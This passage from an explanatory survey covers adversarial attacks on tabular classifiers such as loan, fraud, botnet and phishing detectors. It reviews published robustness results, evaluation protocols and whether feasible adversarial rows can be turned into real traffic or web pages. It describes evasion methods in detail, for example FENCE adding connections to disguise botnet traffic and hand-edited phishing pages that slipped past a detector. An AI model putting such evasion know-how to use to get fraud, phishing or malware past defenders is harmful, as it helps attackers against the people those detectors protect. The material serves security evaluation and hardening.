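An attacker without the trees can query the model or use a substitute. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* allows a comparison, because the researchers ran CAA on nine models and then tried each model's altered rows on all the others. On tree ensembles, CAA consists only of the genetic search, since CAPGD cannot run. The last column gives the lowest robust accuracy that any of the eight substitutes achieved:

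| Target and dataset | No attack | Direct genetic search | Best transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, LCLD | 64.6% | 27.5% | 6.5% (from VIME) |
| XGBoost, LCLD | 67.9% | 10.3% | 10.2% (from VIME) |
| Random forest, URL | 95.9% | 48.3% | 76.3% (from RLN) |
| XGBoost, URL | 97.4% | 16.3% | 46.6% (from TabTransformer) |
| Random forest, WiDS | 49.3% | 11.0% | 11.9% (from TabNet) |
| XGBoost, WiDS | 80.4% | 35.7% | 56.7% (from TabICL) |

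On the LCLD loan data, rows made to fool a neural network also fool the random forest far more often than rows found by searching the forest directly. One likely reason is that the network's smooth score can guide the attack across regions where the forest's score is flat. The direct search also ran for only 100 generations. The forest is therefore much weaker on this data than it appears under direct attack alone.

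A similar kind of model is not always the best substitute. Rows made to attack XGBoost left the LCLD forest at 39.2%, compared with 6.5% for rows made to attack VIME. However, the best substitutes in the table were chosen after the results were known, which a real attacker could not do.

### Tabular foundation models

TabPFNv2 and TabICL are neural networks pretrained on synthetic tables. A lender can use either without further training by supplying labelled loans as context.

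The tests in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* used contexts of up to 10,000 rows and an L2 budget of 0.5. The table gives accuracy before and after a direct CAA attack:

| Model | LCLD | URL | WiDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
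| RLN | 68.1% → 0.0% | 94.4% → 10.6% | 77.5% → 60.9% |
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |

The foundation models are significantly more vulnerable than STG, the most robust model, but on LCLD and URL both do better than RLN. The paper's conclusion that foundation models are significantly more vulnerable than specialised ones therefore does not hold for every specialised model.

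On LCLD, a transfer attack from VIME worked about as well as attacking the foundation models directly. It left TabPFNv2 at 9.9% and TabICL at 8.8%, compared with 9.2% and 10.1% for direct CAA in the same tests. On URL, rows made for VIME only lowered TabPFNv2 from 97.0% to 90.0%, but rows made for RLN lowered TabICL to 17.5%, below the 20.3% from the direct attack. Direct CAA therefore evidently misses some feasible adversarial rows.

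Anyone can download the parameters of TabPFNv2, so the context may be the only part that a lender can keep secret. The researchers tested what this secrecy is worth by attacking a copy of the same model with a different context:

| Target and dataset | No attack | Copy with 10% of the context | Copy with other rows from the training set | Copy with the exact context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, LCLD | 59.6% | 46.0% | 32.6% | 9.2% |
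| TabICL, LCLD | 59.6% | 43.4% | 27.9% | 10.1% |
| TabPFNv2, URL | 97.0% | 62.2% | not tested | 25.4% |
| TabICL, URL | 96.7% | 53.5% | not tested | 20.3% |
| TabPFNv2, WiDS | 70.5% | 36.9% | 35.4% | 30.8% |
| TabICL, WiDS | 75.5% | 50.4% | 40.3% | 30.5% |

According to the paper's text, more rows from the same distribution help the attacker on LCLD more than the exact context does. But its figures show that the exact context helps more, and that the other rows are more useful only when compared with a tenth of that context.

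Hiding the context therefore helps against this attack on LCLD, but the VIME result shows how an attacker could get around it. The VIME model had learned from the full training set, which included the context rows. An attacker with that much data doesn't need to know which 10,000 rows the lender chose.

The same paper proposes a defence that replaces rows of the context with attacked versions and keeps their correct labels. With rows from CAA, this raised TabPFNv2's robust accuracy on LCLD from 9.0% to 41.2%, while retraining the network's parameters on attacked rows raised it only to 12.0%. The defence's effectiveness also depends on which attack is used to build the context. With rows from CAPGD, TabICL kept 95.8% accuracy on URL against CAPGD but only 31.0% against CAA, so testing with the gradient attack alone would have made the defence look nearly perfect.

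### Can an attacker make thousands of queries?

For an outsider, each query may be a loan application or a card payment that somebody records.

Simonetto and colleagues varied the number of queries that MoEvA2 could make for each row. The table gives robust accuracy:

| Model and dataset | 2,500 queries | 10,000 queries | 40,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN, LCLD | 1.7% | 0.6% | 7.6% |
| VIME, URL | 78.5% | 56.5% | 29.3% |
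| RLN, CTU-13 | 96.4% | 94.0% | 1.0% |

Even the smallest of these query budgets is unrealistic for a loan applicant. A fraudster who tested one payment a minute would need almost two days for 2,500 queries and a week for 10,000, all to disguise a single payment. The tests could also change the row. The toy fraud detector in an earlier section counts recent payments on the card, so every test would make the next payment look more suspicious. HopSkipJump also works close to the decision boundary, where about half of its queries would trigger the alarm.

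The answers to an attacker's queries may also be misleading. When the system that Simonetto and colleagues describe quarantines a row, the attacker sees only a rejection and cannot tell whether the model or the constraint check caused it. A label-only attack could then use its queries to trace the edge of the constraints instead of the model's decision boundary.

An attacker can query a detector much more easily if they can run it privately, for instance because it is part of a security product that anyone can buy. This is more likely for phishing and malware detectors than for a bank's internal credit model.

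For a model behind a monitored service, a transfer attack is more plausible. Itzhakev and colleagues point out that it can require only one query to the target. An attacker able to send a few more might submit rows made for several substitute models. On URL, rows made for VIME left RLN at 59.5%, while rows made for TabTransformer left it at 17.1%, so trying a different substitute could make a large difference.

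## How far do attacks that ignore constraints misstate a model's weakness?

Attacks designed for images often turn a table row into an impossible one. Sheatsley and colleagues, for example, found that up to 82% of PGD's rows broke the constraints they had learned. The raw success rate counts such rows as successes, and the feasible success rate counts them as failures. Neither rate measures how many rows an attacker who respects the constraints could get past the model.

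### PGD with and without a solver

In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues ran plain PGD against two neural networks, one for loans (LCLD) and one for botnet traffic (CTU-13). They also passed PGD's output to a solver to search for a nearby row that satisfied the constraints. PGD cannot attack random forests, so they attacked those with an older method by Papernot and colleagues, which also ignores relations between columns.

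| Model | Dataset | Attack | Raw success rate | Rows that satisfy the constraints and the budget | Feasible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | LCLD | PGD | 22.20% | 0% | 0% |
| Neural network | LCLD | PGD, then solver | 0% | 2.43% | 0% |
| Neural network | CTU-13 | PGD | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Neural network | CTU-13 | PGD, then solver | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Random forest | LCLD | Papernot | 11.86% | 0% | 0% |
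| Random forest | CTU-13 | Papernot | 13.02% | 79.36% | 0% |
| Random forest | Malware | Papernot | 51.99% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | URL | Papernot | 11.25% | 84.23% | 8.50% |

On the CTU-13 dataset, the PGD attack fooled the network every time, but every row it produced violated the data constraints. A constraint solver then changed the rows to satisfy the constraints, and the network classified all of them correctly. The solver, like DPLL, does not use the model when it changes a row.

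On LCLD, the solver found a feasible row for only 2.43% of the loans. Such a row always exists, because the original loan satisfies the constraints and lies within the budget. The solver probably failed because of the nonlinear equations, such as the instalment formula, so its failures are weak evidence about the model. *CaFA* had much more success with a solver, but it used a different attack and looser constraints learned from data.

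When the random forest for botnet traffic was attacked, most of the altered rows satisfied the constraints and 13% fooled the model, but no row did both. If the two outcomes were unrelated, about 10% of the rows would have done both. The attack may have left many rows almost unchanged, so that they still satisfied the constraints but didn't fool the model.

The constraint-unaware attack had feasible successes only on the URL dataset. It fooled the forest on 127 of 1,129 phishing addresses, and 96 of those rows were feasible. As with the transfer attacks, small changes often didn't break URL's rules. Even so, MoEvA2 succeeded on more addresses, 360.

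### Overstatement and understatement

A small example shows how both measures can go wrong. Suppose a model correctly predicts default for ten loans, and an attacker runs PGD on each of them:

| Number of loans | Does PGD's row fool the model? | Is PGD's row feasible? | Does any feasible row within the budget fool the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes, a different one |
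| 3 | Yes | No | No |
| 1 | No | Either | Yes |
| 1 | No | Either | No |

PGD fools the model on eight of the ten loans, a raw success rate of 80%. Only one of the eight altered rows is feasible, a feasible success rate of 10%. The model is actually vulnerable on six loans, or 60%, so the raw rate overstates its weakness and the feasible rate understates it. A constraint-aware attack that succeeded on five of the six would give 50%, which is closer but still too low.

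The four loans in the second line account for most of the understatement. The $10,000 loan in the genetic-search example is of this kind. Throwing out the infeasible $11,620 version still leaves the model vulnerable to the feasible $5,000 version, which changes the amount in the opposite direction.

For a given set of constraints and budget, a feasible success rate cannot overstate the model's weakness, because every success is a feasible row that fools the model. A raw rate can overstate or understate it. If two of the three loans in the third line belonged in the fourth, PGD's raw success rate would be 60%, but the model would be vulnerable on 80% of the loans. A raw rate is a reliable upper limit only if the attack never misses an adversarial row, and PGD does not guarantee that.

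The 2021 results include errors in both directions. MoEvA2's feasible success rate gives a minimum for each model's true weakness:

- The raw rate was too low for the LCLD network (22.20%, when the true figure was at least 97.48%), the LCLD forest (11.86%, at least 41.51%) and the URL forest (11.25%, at least 31.89%).
- It was correct for the CTU-13 network, at 100%.
- It was higher than MoEvA2's rate for the CTU-13 forest (13.02% and 5.41%) and the malware forest (51.99% and 39.30%). These may be overstatements, unless MoEvA2 missed feasible rows.

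The constraint-unaware attack understated the weakness of three of the six models even when its impossible rows counted as successes. When those rows were discarded, it understated the weakness of all six.

*TabularBench* warns that ignoring constraints overestimates robustness, which seems to contradict the usual complaint that raw scores exaggerate the danger. The difference probably comes from scoring. Simonetto and colleagues revert any infeasible row to the original and count it as correctly classified, so an attack that ignores constraints rarely succeeds and the model looks safe.

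### FraudBench: the same model under three protocols

PGD and MoEvA2 differ in much more than how they treat constraints, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the constraints. Zeng and colleagues designed FraudBench to do this. They keep the data, the model, the budget and the random seed the same, and change only the evaluation protocol:

- **Protocol A** runs the attack without constraints and keeps all its output.
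- **Protocol B** takes the same output and filters out the infeasible rows.
- **Protocol C** enforces constraints inside the attack. Its first version, C1, repairs the row after every step. For loans, it replaces the instalment with the value from the formula. For payments, it keeps only the largest entry of each one-hot block. The second version, C2, also stops the attack from changing immutable features, which the paper calls mutability masking.

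They mainly report the number of *feasible-flipped* rows (feasible rows on which the model's prediction has changed) and PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. PR-AUC measures how well a model ranks frauds or defaults above other rows. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of frauds or defaults in the data. PR-AUC suits fraud data better than accuracy does, because a model that never predicts fraud can be over 99% accurate when fraud is rare.

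The table gives a neural network's PR-AUC and, in brackets, the number of feasible-flipped rows, averaged over three runs. Sparkov is a dataset of simulated card payments.

| Dataset | No attack | A: no constraints | B: filtering afterwards | C1: repair at each step | C2: repair and masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 0.308 | 0.105 (3.7) | 0.306 (3.7) | 0.105 (2,071.0) | 0.105 (2,832.3) |
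| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 (0) | 0.433 (0) | 0.079 (93.7) | 0.412 (4.3) |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 (0) | 0.626 (0) | 0.440 (17.0) | 0.501 (13.0) |

A fourth dataset, CCFD, serves as a control. Its card-payment features are anonymised combinations of the original columns, so they have no meaningful constraints. Filtering should therefore change nothing, and Protocols A and B do give identical results.

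On LCLD, filtering makes the model look almost impossible to fool, but C2 produces about 765 times as many feasible-flipped rows as filtering does. C2's PR-AUC of 0.105 is close to the lowest possible value for data with 20% defaults, roughly 0.11. Under attack, the model must therefore rank nearly all defaulted loans as safer than nearly all repaid ones. Protocol A gives the same PR-AUC as C2, so the unconstrained score didn't exaggerate the damage on this dataset.

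Masking increases the number of feasible-flipped loans, even though it gives the attacker fewer features to change. The attack changed about 2,830 predictions in both cases, judging by the share that were feasible (73.2% under C1 and 100% under C2). Masking probably made more of them feasible by stopping the attack from breaking rules that C1 doesn't repair, such as the rule that a borrower's open credit accounts cannot outnumber their total accounts. A borrower cannot edit those records, so C2 leaves them alone and the rule continues to hold.

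On IEEE-CIS, masking has the opposite effect. It cuts the number of feasible-flipped payments from 93.7 to 4.3, and PR-AUC returns almost to its level before the attack. Zeng and colleagues say this is because the network relies mostly on features that a fraudster cannot change. The unconstrained attack greatly exaggerates the danger here, lowering PR-AUC by 83%, compared with 5% for C2. On Sparkov, the reductions are 99% and 20%.

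Zeng and colleagues warn that Protocol B's PR-AUC measures how many attacks a filter removes, not how robust the model is. According to the paper, Protocol B calculates this score only on feasible rows. On IEEE-CIS, the attack produced no feasible rows, which would leave nothing to score, but the reported PR-AUC is 0.433, exactly the value before the attack. The benchmark seems to have replaced infeasible rows with the originals.

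### Do the protocols rank models differently?

A lender choosing between models may care more about their order than about the exact scores. Zeng and colleagues compared a neural network, XGBoost and an ensemble that averages the predictions of those two and a logistic regression. They used Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and therefore works on tree models. The table gives PR-AUC under Protocol A and then under Protocol B:

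| Dataset | Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 0.109 / 0.432 | 0.037 / 0.548 | 0.063 / 0.516 |
| LCLD | 0.121 / 0.305 | 0.179 / 0.360 | 0.139 / 0.367 |
| Sparkov | 0.003 / 0.625 | 0.109 / 0.678 | 0.074 / 0.507 |

On IEEE-CIS, the network is the best model under Protocol A and the worst under Protocol B, while XGBoost goes from worst to best. On LCLD, the ensemble replaces XGBoost as the best model. On Sparkov, XGBoost stays first, but the other two models swap places.

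Neither ranking in these reversals shows which model would best withstand a constraint-aware attacker. The network's scores under Protocol B are within 0.003 of its scores before any attack, because filtering removes nearly all the harmful rows. The comparison is therefore largely between an unrealistic attack and almost no attack. Zeng and colleagues ran Square Attack only under Protocols A and B.

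In their defence experiments under C2 on IEEE-CIS, the ensemble has a PR-AUC of 0.030 and the neural network 0.412, although the ensemble had looked better after filtering. The ensemble includes XGBoost, which has no gradient, so the two models may not have faced equally strong attacks.

In *TabularBench*, Simonetto and colleagues measured the robustness of many neural networks to attacks with and without constraints. Under standard training, they found no relation between the two measures. After adversarial training with synthetic data, they found a linear relation for only three of the five designs (STG, TabTransformer and VIME). Resistance to unconstrained attacks is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model that has to resist feasible attacks.

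### How reliable is FraudBench?

*FraudBench* is a preprint, and its main results come from three runs. The experiments use a 10% sample of each dataset and hold out a fifth of that sample for testing. The LCLD test set therefore has about 26,800 loans, but the CCFD test set has only about 10 fraudulent payments, and its PR-AUC varies widely between runs. If the attack covered every loan in the LCLD test set, the 2,832.3 feasible-flipped loans are about 11% of them. The count includes flips in both directions, so some could be good loans that the model now classifies as defaults, which no borrower would want.

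The attack runs for only ten iterations, and Zeng and colleagues leave a broader comparison with MoEvA2 and CAA to future work. A stronger search could find feasible rows that theirs missed, so the low count on IEEE-CIS doesn't prove that the model is safe.

The budget also prevents the attack from changing a category. Any L∞ budget below 1 has this effect on columns of 0s and 1s when the attack cannot accumulate its steps. Here the active column can fall only to 0.9, so repair always restores the original category. A fraudster who can use a different type of card therefore has an option that this attack can never find, even if the mask marks card type as mutable.

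On LCLD, the error could go the other way. Like CAPGD, the attack repairs the row last, which can take it outside the budget, and the benchmark doesn't recheck the distance before counting the row as feasible-flipped.

The baseline is also confusing. Zeng and colleagues describe the attack in Protocols A and B as "unmodified CAPGD", but the CAPGD that Simonetto and colleagues published enforces constraints. With LCLD's constraints switched on, far more than 0.1% of its output should have been feasible, so the benchmark seems to have run CAPGD without them. That would make it a reasonable unconstrained attack, but the 3.7 feasible-flipped rows would then not show how the published CAPGD performs.

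These problems affect the exact numbers more than the main finding on LCLD. With the same nominal budget, the same attack produced hundreds of times more rows that satisfied the constraints and flipped the model's prediction when it enforced the constraints at every step. Exceeding the budget in one column seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Can impossible rows still help to train a safer model?

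An attack that is unsuitable for testing a model may still help harden it, for instance through adversarial training. Hardening needs many examples, and realistic ones take much longer to produce. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi et al., IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2023) reports that a realistic botnet example took about 8 times as long as a PGD example. A realistic malware example took 45 seconds, over 22,000 times as long.

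They hardened models with cheap, unrealistic examples and then tested them against realistic attacks in three domains. In the botnet domain, the realistic attack was FENCE, which corrects related traffic features after each gradient step. For malware it was AIMED, which modifies the program file itself and checks that the program still works. The text domain, which has no tables, provides a comparison. There the realistic attack, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms, while the cheap attack misspells them. The table gives accuracy under the realistic attack, with ranges where there were three datasets:

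| Domain | No hardening | Hardened with unrealistic examples | Hardened with the realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5.5–16.1% | 9.3–19.2% | 17.7–43.2% |
| Botnet traffic | 0–84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

In the botnet domain, PGD examples hardened the model as well as realistic ones did, although none of them satisfied the constraints. They also reduced the model's ordinary performance less. On traffic from the Virut botnet, the area under the ROC curve, a measure of ranking, fell from 80.0% to 78.8% after hardening with PGD and to 71.9% with FENCE.

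Dyrmishi and colleagues explain this by comparing the directions in which the two attacks move a row. The cosine similarity between PGD's and FENCE's directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.88 to 0.97. Both attacks also made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. A model that learns to resist PGD's change to that feature apparently resists FENCE's too.

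The 100% result shows only that the hardened models resist FENCE, a gradient-based attack. On another neural network trained on CTU-13, the gradient-based attack C-PGD found no successful examples that satisfied the constraints, while the genetic search MoEvA2 succeeded every time. So a genetic search might still fool the hardened models.

For malware, training on PGD examples hardly helped. Training on MoEvA2 examples also hardly helped, leaving accuracy under AIMED at 75.8%, even though all of them satisfied the written constraints. So satisfying the constraints isn't enough to make an example useful for hardening. Examples from both attacks had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 with AIMED's. MoEvA2 mostly changed features that count byte values, while AIMED also changed many that record which system functions a program imports.

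The attacks also moved the rows by very different amounts. Dyrmishi and colleagues divide the length of each move by the distance to the nearest harmless program that the model classifies correctly. The average ratio was 0.02 for PGD and MoEvA2, but 42.26 for AIMED. A few extreme files probably dominate AIMED's average. The paper lists standard deviations of 629.34 for MoEvA2 and 0 for AIMED, but these seem to be swapped. MoEvA2 had a small distance budget in this experiment, so the result doesn't show whether larger feasible changes would have made better training examples.

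More training on the same kinds of examples didn't solve the problem. Increasing the unrealistic malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 left accuracy under the AIMED attack about the same, and four times as many training rounds on misspelled text brought no further gain.

The 2024 experiments with CAA extend the evidence to loans, phishing and intensive care. Simonetto and colleagues trained networks on ordinary PGD examples and then attacked them with CAA, which counts only feasible successes. The table gives robust accuracy before and after this training:

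| Model | URL | LCLD | WiDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8.9% → 56.7% | 7.9% → 70.3% | 45.9% → 65.1% |
| RLN | 10.8% → 56.2% | 0.0% → 63.0% | 60.9% → 66.6% |
| VIME | 49.5% → 69.8% | 2.4% → 10.4% | 50.3% → 52.1% |
| STG | 58.0% → 90.0% | 53.6% → 12.1% | 63.8% → 45.2% |
| TabNet | 11.0% → 91.8% | 0.4% → 0.0% | 5.3% → 58.4% |

PGD examples helped in 12 of these 15 cases, often by a large margin. The three failures came with a drop in ordinary accuracy. For example, even without an attack, the hardened STG model on LCLD recognised only 15.6% of the loans that defaulted, and TabNet recognised none. The experiment didn't include networks trained on feasible examples, so it doesn't show whether such examples would have worked better.

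*FraudBench* also reports gains from adversarial training on CAPGD examples. Under C2, the neural network's PR-AUC rose from 0.105 to 0.316 on LCLD, from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.501 to 0.577 on Sparkov. A simpler defence, which cuts off numerical values more than three standard deviations from the mean, made no difference on LCLD and lowered PR-AUC on the other two. The attack's budget was a tenth of a standard deviation, so few altered values would be extreme enough for this defence to catch.

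## Can a feasible row be turned into real traffic or a real web page?

An attacker sends packets or publishes a web page, and the defender's software computes the detector's input row from what it observes. A feasible adversarial row therefore helps the attacker only if it is also realizable, meaning that the attacker can produce traffic or a page with those features.

### From traffic to a row, and back

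Botnet detectors trained on CTU-13 typically count what a computer sends on each network port during a fixed period. Suppose that in one minute a computer makes two connections on port 443, one with 4 packets and 600 bytes, and the other with 10 packets and 9,000 bytes. The row stores the total over both connections, the smallest value and the largest value:

| | Packets (total / smallest / largest) | Bytes (total / smallest / largest) |
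|---|---|---|
| Original traffic | 14 / 4 / 10 | 9,600 / 600 / 9,000 |
| One 1,000-byte packet added to the shorter connection | 15 / 5 / 10 | 10,600 / 1,600 / 9,000 |
| Row from an attack on the features | 14 / 4 / 9 | 9,600 / 600 / 9,000 |

Adding one packet changes four features and may also change the connection's duration, but the attack on the features changed only one feature. The resulting row passes the usual checks because the smallest value is below the largest, the largest is below the total, and no packet needs more than 1,500 bytes. However, the row gives a total of 14 packets, while its connections of 4 and 9 packets add up to 13, so no traffic can produce it.

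One more rule would catch the error. With n connections, the total must lie between largest + (n − 1) × smallest and smallest + (n − 1) × largest. Even with that rule added, others may still be missing.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls this difficulty the *inverse feature-mapping problem*. The procedure φ turns an object z into a row x, but usually nobody can run it backwards. Some rows match no object, as in the example, and others match many, because the table above doesn't record where the packets went or what they contained. The attacker needs only one suitable object, but can't tell from the row how to build it.

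If the feature mapping φ is differentiable, the attacker can follow the gradient back through it to the object. Counting packets and parsing a web page are not differentiable, so the attacker has to try changes to the object itself. Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of search. One starts with random changes and learns which ones help, and the other chooses changes by roughly following the model's gradient.

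### Four requirements for a real attack

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four requirements that anyone designing an attack on real objects should state in advance. The examples in the table apply them to botnets and phishing:

| Requirement | Botnet traffic | Phishing page |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations: the attacker can make the change | Add connections to a server under the attacker's control | Edit the page's own code |
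| Preserved semantics: the object still does its job | The bot still receives commands | The form still collects passwords |
| Plausibility: the object looks genuine to a person | An analyst sees nothing odd in the traffic | A visitor sees a familiar login page |
| Robustness to preprocessing: ordinary filtering doesn't undo the change | The added traffic survives firewalls and filters | The added code survives the removal of unused code |

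No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define preserved semantics by a set of tests that the original and the altered object must both pass. An attack can therefore meet the definition and still break something the tests don't cover. People often have to judge whether the altered object is plausible.

For preprocessing, they require that a filter A that the defender might apply leave the altered object T(z) exactly as it is, so that A(T(z)) = T(z). This is stricter than an attacker needs, because a filter that strips blank lines from a page would violate the equation without stopping the attack.

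Some earlier attacks on Android malware detectors met one requirement but missed another. One attack only added entries to an app's manifest, the file that lists its components and permissions. The malware still worked, but a defender could find and discard permissions that the app never used. Another attack left traces that simple checks without machine learning could detect.

Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) have since published an extended version of the paper under the same title.

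### What a feasible row proves

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if some row both fools the model and satisfies the feature constraints. Researchers therefore have a reason to attack rows first, because they can stop if no such row exists. But a failed search doesn't prove that no such row exists, as C-PGD's failure on CTU-13 showed.

They also argue that a feasible adversarial row is enough for a real attack if the attacker has a valid way to produce every feasible change to the features exactly. This is close to true for the pixels of an image file, which an attacker can set one by one, but not for network traffic. The condition is stricter than a single attack requires, since the attacker only needs to be able to produce one adversarial row.

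Building the object usually changes features the attacker didn't intend to change. Pierazzi and colleagues call these *side-effect features* and write them as η, so the finished object has the features x + δ + η instead of x + δ. For example, a program that calls a new function may also need the libraries that function depends on.

Side effects can undo an attack that only just succeeds. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when an object's score is above 0, and an attacker finds a feasible row with a score of −0.1. If the side effects add 0.3, the finished object scores 0.2 and triggers the alarm. With the same side effects, a row that scored −1.0 would produce an object that scores −0.7 and evades the detector. An attacker may therefore prefer a larger change to the row than the smallest one that works, and Pierazzi and colleagues consider a limit on feature changes less relevant for attacks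 on real objects.

One attack on Android malware detectors copies working pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones, along with the code those pieces need to run. In tests on about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, it evaded DREBIN, a well-known malware detector, and a hardened version of DREBIN. It took a few minutes per app on average. The researchers expect the malware to keep working because the attack only adds code.

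### FENCE: changing a whole family of features

*FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) applies a similar principle to botnet traffic by only adding connections. It takes logs from Zeek, a network monitor that records one line per connection, and summarises them by port and minute. This gives 756 features, and the attacker can change the 432 that describe sent traffic.

FENCE groups the features into *families* that have to change together, with one family for each port. Each iteration works as follows:

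1. The attack computes the gradient for the mutable features and picks the feature with the largest one. If that is the number of bytes sent on port 443, the attack updates the whole family for port 443.
2. If the gradient shows that more connections would make the traffic look harmless, the attack adds a fixed number of them.
3. It uses the gradient to choose how many packets each new connection sends.
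4. It sets the bytes and the duration, and cuts them back if they break a limit, such as 1,500 bytes per packet.
5. It updates the smallest and largest values for the port.
6. If the row has moved too far from the original, the attack halves the change in packets and recalculates the rest of the family.

The loop ends when the detector classifies the row as benign or the iterations run out. FENCE then translates a successful row into the log records that would produce it.

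In a published example, the attack adds 12 TCP connections on port 443. The record for the new traffic has 87 packets of 1,292 bytes each, for a total of 112,404 bytes. This is within the limit of 130,500 bytes for 87 packets, or 1,500 per packet. If the gradient step had produced 1,600 bytes per packet, the attack would have cut the total from 139,200 bytes to 130,500.

Suppose the bot had already made five connections on that port, and that all 12 new ones match the published record. The family then changes like this:

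| Feature for port 443 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TCP connections | 5 | 17 |
| Packets sent, total | 60 | 1,104 |
| Packets sent, smallest connection | 4 | 4 |
| Packets sent, largest connection | 20 | 87 |
| Bytes sent, total | 24,000 | 1,372,848 |
| Bytes sent, smallest connection | 500 | 500 |
| Bytes sent, largest connection | 9,000 | 112,404 |

An attack that raised only the total bytes would leave 60 packets carrying almost 23,000 bytes each. FENCE avoids this by starting from connections the attacker could add and deriving the features from them.

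### How much traffic does the attack need?

Chernikova and Oprea trained a neural network on two recordings of the Neris botnet and attacked rows from a third. Before the attack, the network correctly flagged 397 of the 407 malicious rows. Their attack, FENCE, succeeded 99% of the time at an L2 distance of 16. The network's AUC, which measures how well it ranks malicious rows above benign ones, fell from 0.98 to 0.93 at a distance of 8, 0.77 at 10 and 0.12 at 12. An AUC of 0.12 means the network usually ranks an altered botnet row as safer than a benign one.

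At distances above 10, every successful attack needed at most 12 new connections. At distances above 12, changing the traffic on a single port was enough. But the number of connections added to a port is a setting of the attack, so 12 may not be the smallest number that works. If all 12 connections match the published record, the attacker would also have to send about 1.3 megabytes and keep each connection open for more than seven minutes.

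The server's replies are a bigger problem. The attack assumes that the server never answers, so it leaves the received-traffic features unchanged. In an ordinary TCP connection, the server has to respond before any data can flow, and it keeps acknowledging what arrives. Real connections would therefore normally change those features too, a side effect in Pierazzi and colleagues' sense. One-sided records do occur, and Chernikova and Oprea print an existing log entry with 110 packets sent and none received. But a firewall that checks for a proper TCP handshake might block such traffic.

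Chernikova and Oprea argue that the botnet keeps working because the attack leaves its existing connections unchanged. This is reasonable, but they did not send or replay any traffic to test it.

FENCE also attacked a detector of malicious web domains, succeeding on 98.3% of 412 rows at a distance of 20. When a standard image attack was used instead and the dependent features were corrected afterwards, only 2 of the 412 rows still fooled the model (about 0.5%, although the paper prints 0.005%).

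One of FENCE's successful rows for this detector raises the domain's registration age from 349 to 3,616. If the unit is days, an attacker who registered the domain would have to wait almost nine years. The row satisfies the constraints and a domain of that age can exist, but this attacker can't produce one in any useful time. Chernikova and Oprea acknowledge the cost and suggest making the feature immutable if it is too high.

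### Rebuilding phishing pages from altered rows

*CaFA* went further and produced altered web pages. It started with 11 recent phishing pages from PhishTank, a public archive, all of which its neural network detected. The original dataset came without code for computing its features, so *CaFA* used its own. It then ran several attacks on each page's row and used the altered row as a guide for editing the page and its address by hand.

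| Attack | Pages rebuilt that evaded the detector, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| PGD | 0 |
| PGD with clauses from Valiant's algorithm | 2 |
| TabPGD | 3 |
| TabPGD with few changed features (CWL0) | 6 |
| Full CaFA, with denial constraints | 6 |

Sheatsley and colleagues used clauses of this kind in 2021, so CaFA had three times as many successes as that earlier approach. With only 11 pages, the success rates are very uncertain. The exact 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 11 is about 23% to 83%.

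TabPGD did better than plain PGD because it kept values to the right type and range, so that an address had a whole number of characters and a reasonable length. Limiting the number of changed features produced three more successes. It also reduced the manual work, since editing a few links is easier than changing several interdependent parts of the page.

The denial constraints brought no further improvement because they missed the relations that mattered. *CaFA* gives the example of an impossible row in which 100% of a page's links are empty and 20% lead to other sites. The mined constraints did capture simpler facts, such as that an address cannot contain more digits than characters. But they compare each column only with the same column in another row, so they cannot directly require two percentages to add up to at most 100%.

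One of the rebuilt pages imitated a login page for Office 365 and other services. Its recipe had three changes:

- The address grew from 112 to 113 characters.
- The number of digits in the address fell from 15 to 14.
- The page now contained a function for sending information by email.

The researchers placed the email function in code that never runs. They report that the page looked the same, still worked and evaded the detector. This meets three of Pierazzi and colleagues' requirements, but probably not robustness to preprocessing. A defender who removed unreachable code before computing the features would restore the third feature to its original value, and the remaining two changes might not be enough to evade the detector.

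### What did each study check?

| Objects | What the researchers produced | Did they test the detector on the object? | Evidence that it still did its job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network flows (AURORA, 2026) | Rows with valid types and categories | No | None |
| Botnet traffic (FENCE, 2019) | Rows and matching log records | No | An argument that adding connections breaks nothing |
| Phishing pages (CaFA, 2024) | Edited pages and addresses | Yes | The researchers report that the pages still worked |
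| Android apps (2019) | Altered apps | Yes | The attack only adds code |

Some recent work on network intrusion still changes only the rows of a dataset, without producing real traffic. In the AURORA experiments by Silva and colleagues, the attacks could change the recorded state of a connection, such as whether it ended in a reset. In the original sample, 371 of 1,000 flows ended in a reset, and the constrained HopSkipJump attack changed the column for that state 126 times. Each new value is a valid category, but the state depends on how both computers opened and closed the connection, so an attacker who controls only one of them cannot simply choose it.

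To test FENCE on real traffic, researchers would send the added connections over an isolated laboratory network while the bot was running. They would log the traffic with Zeek and recompute all 756 features from that log before querying the detector. This would reveal side effects such as replies from the server. They would also need to check that the bot still received and carried out its commands, because the detector's output cannot show that.

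## How can a loan applicant manipulate a credit model?

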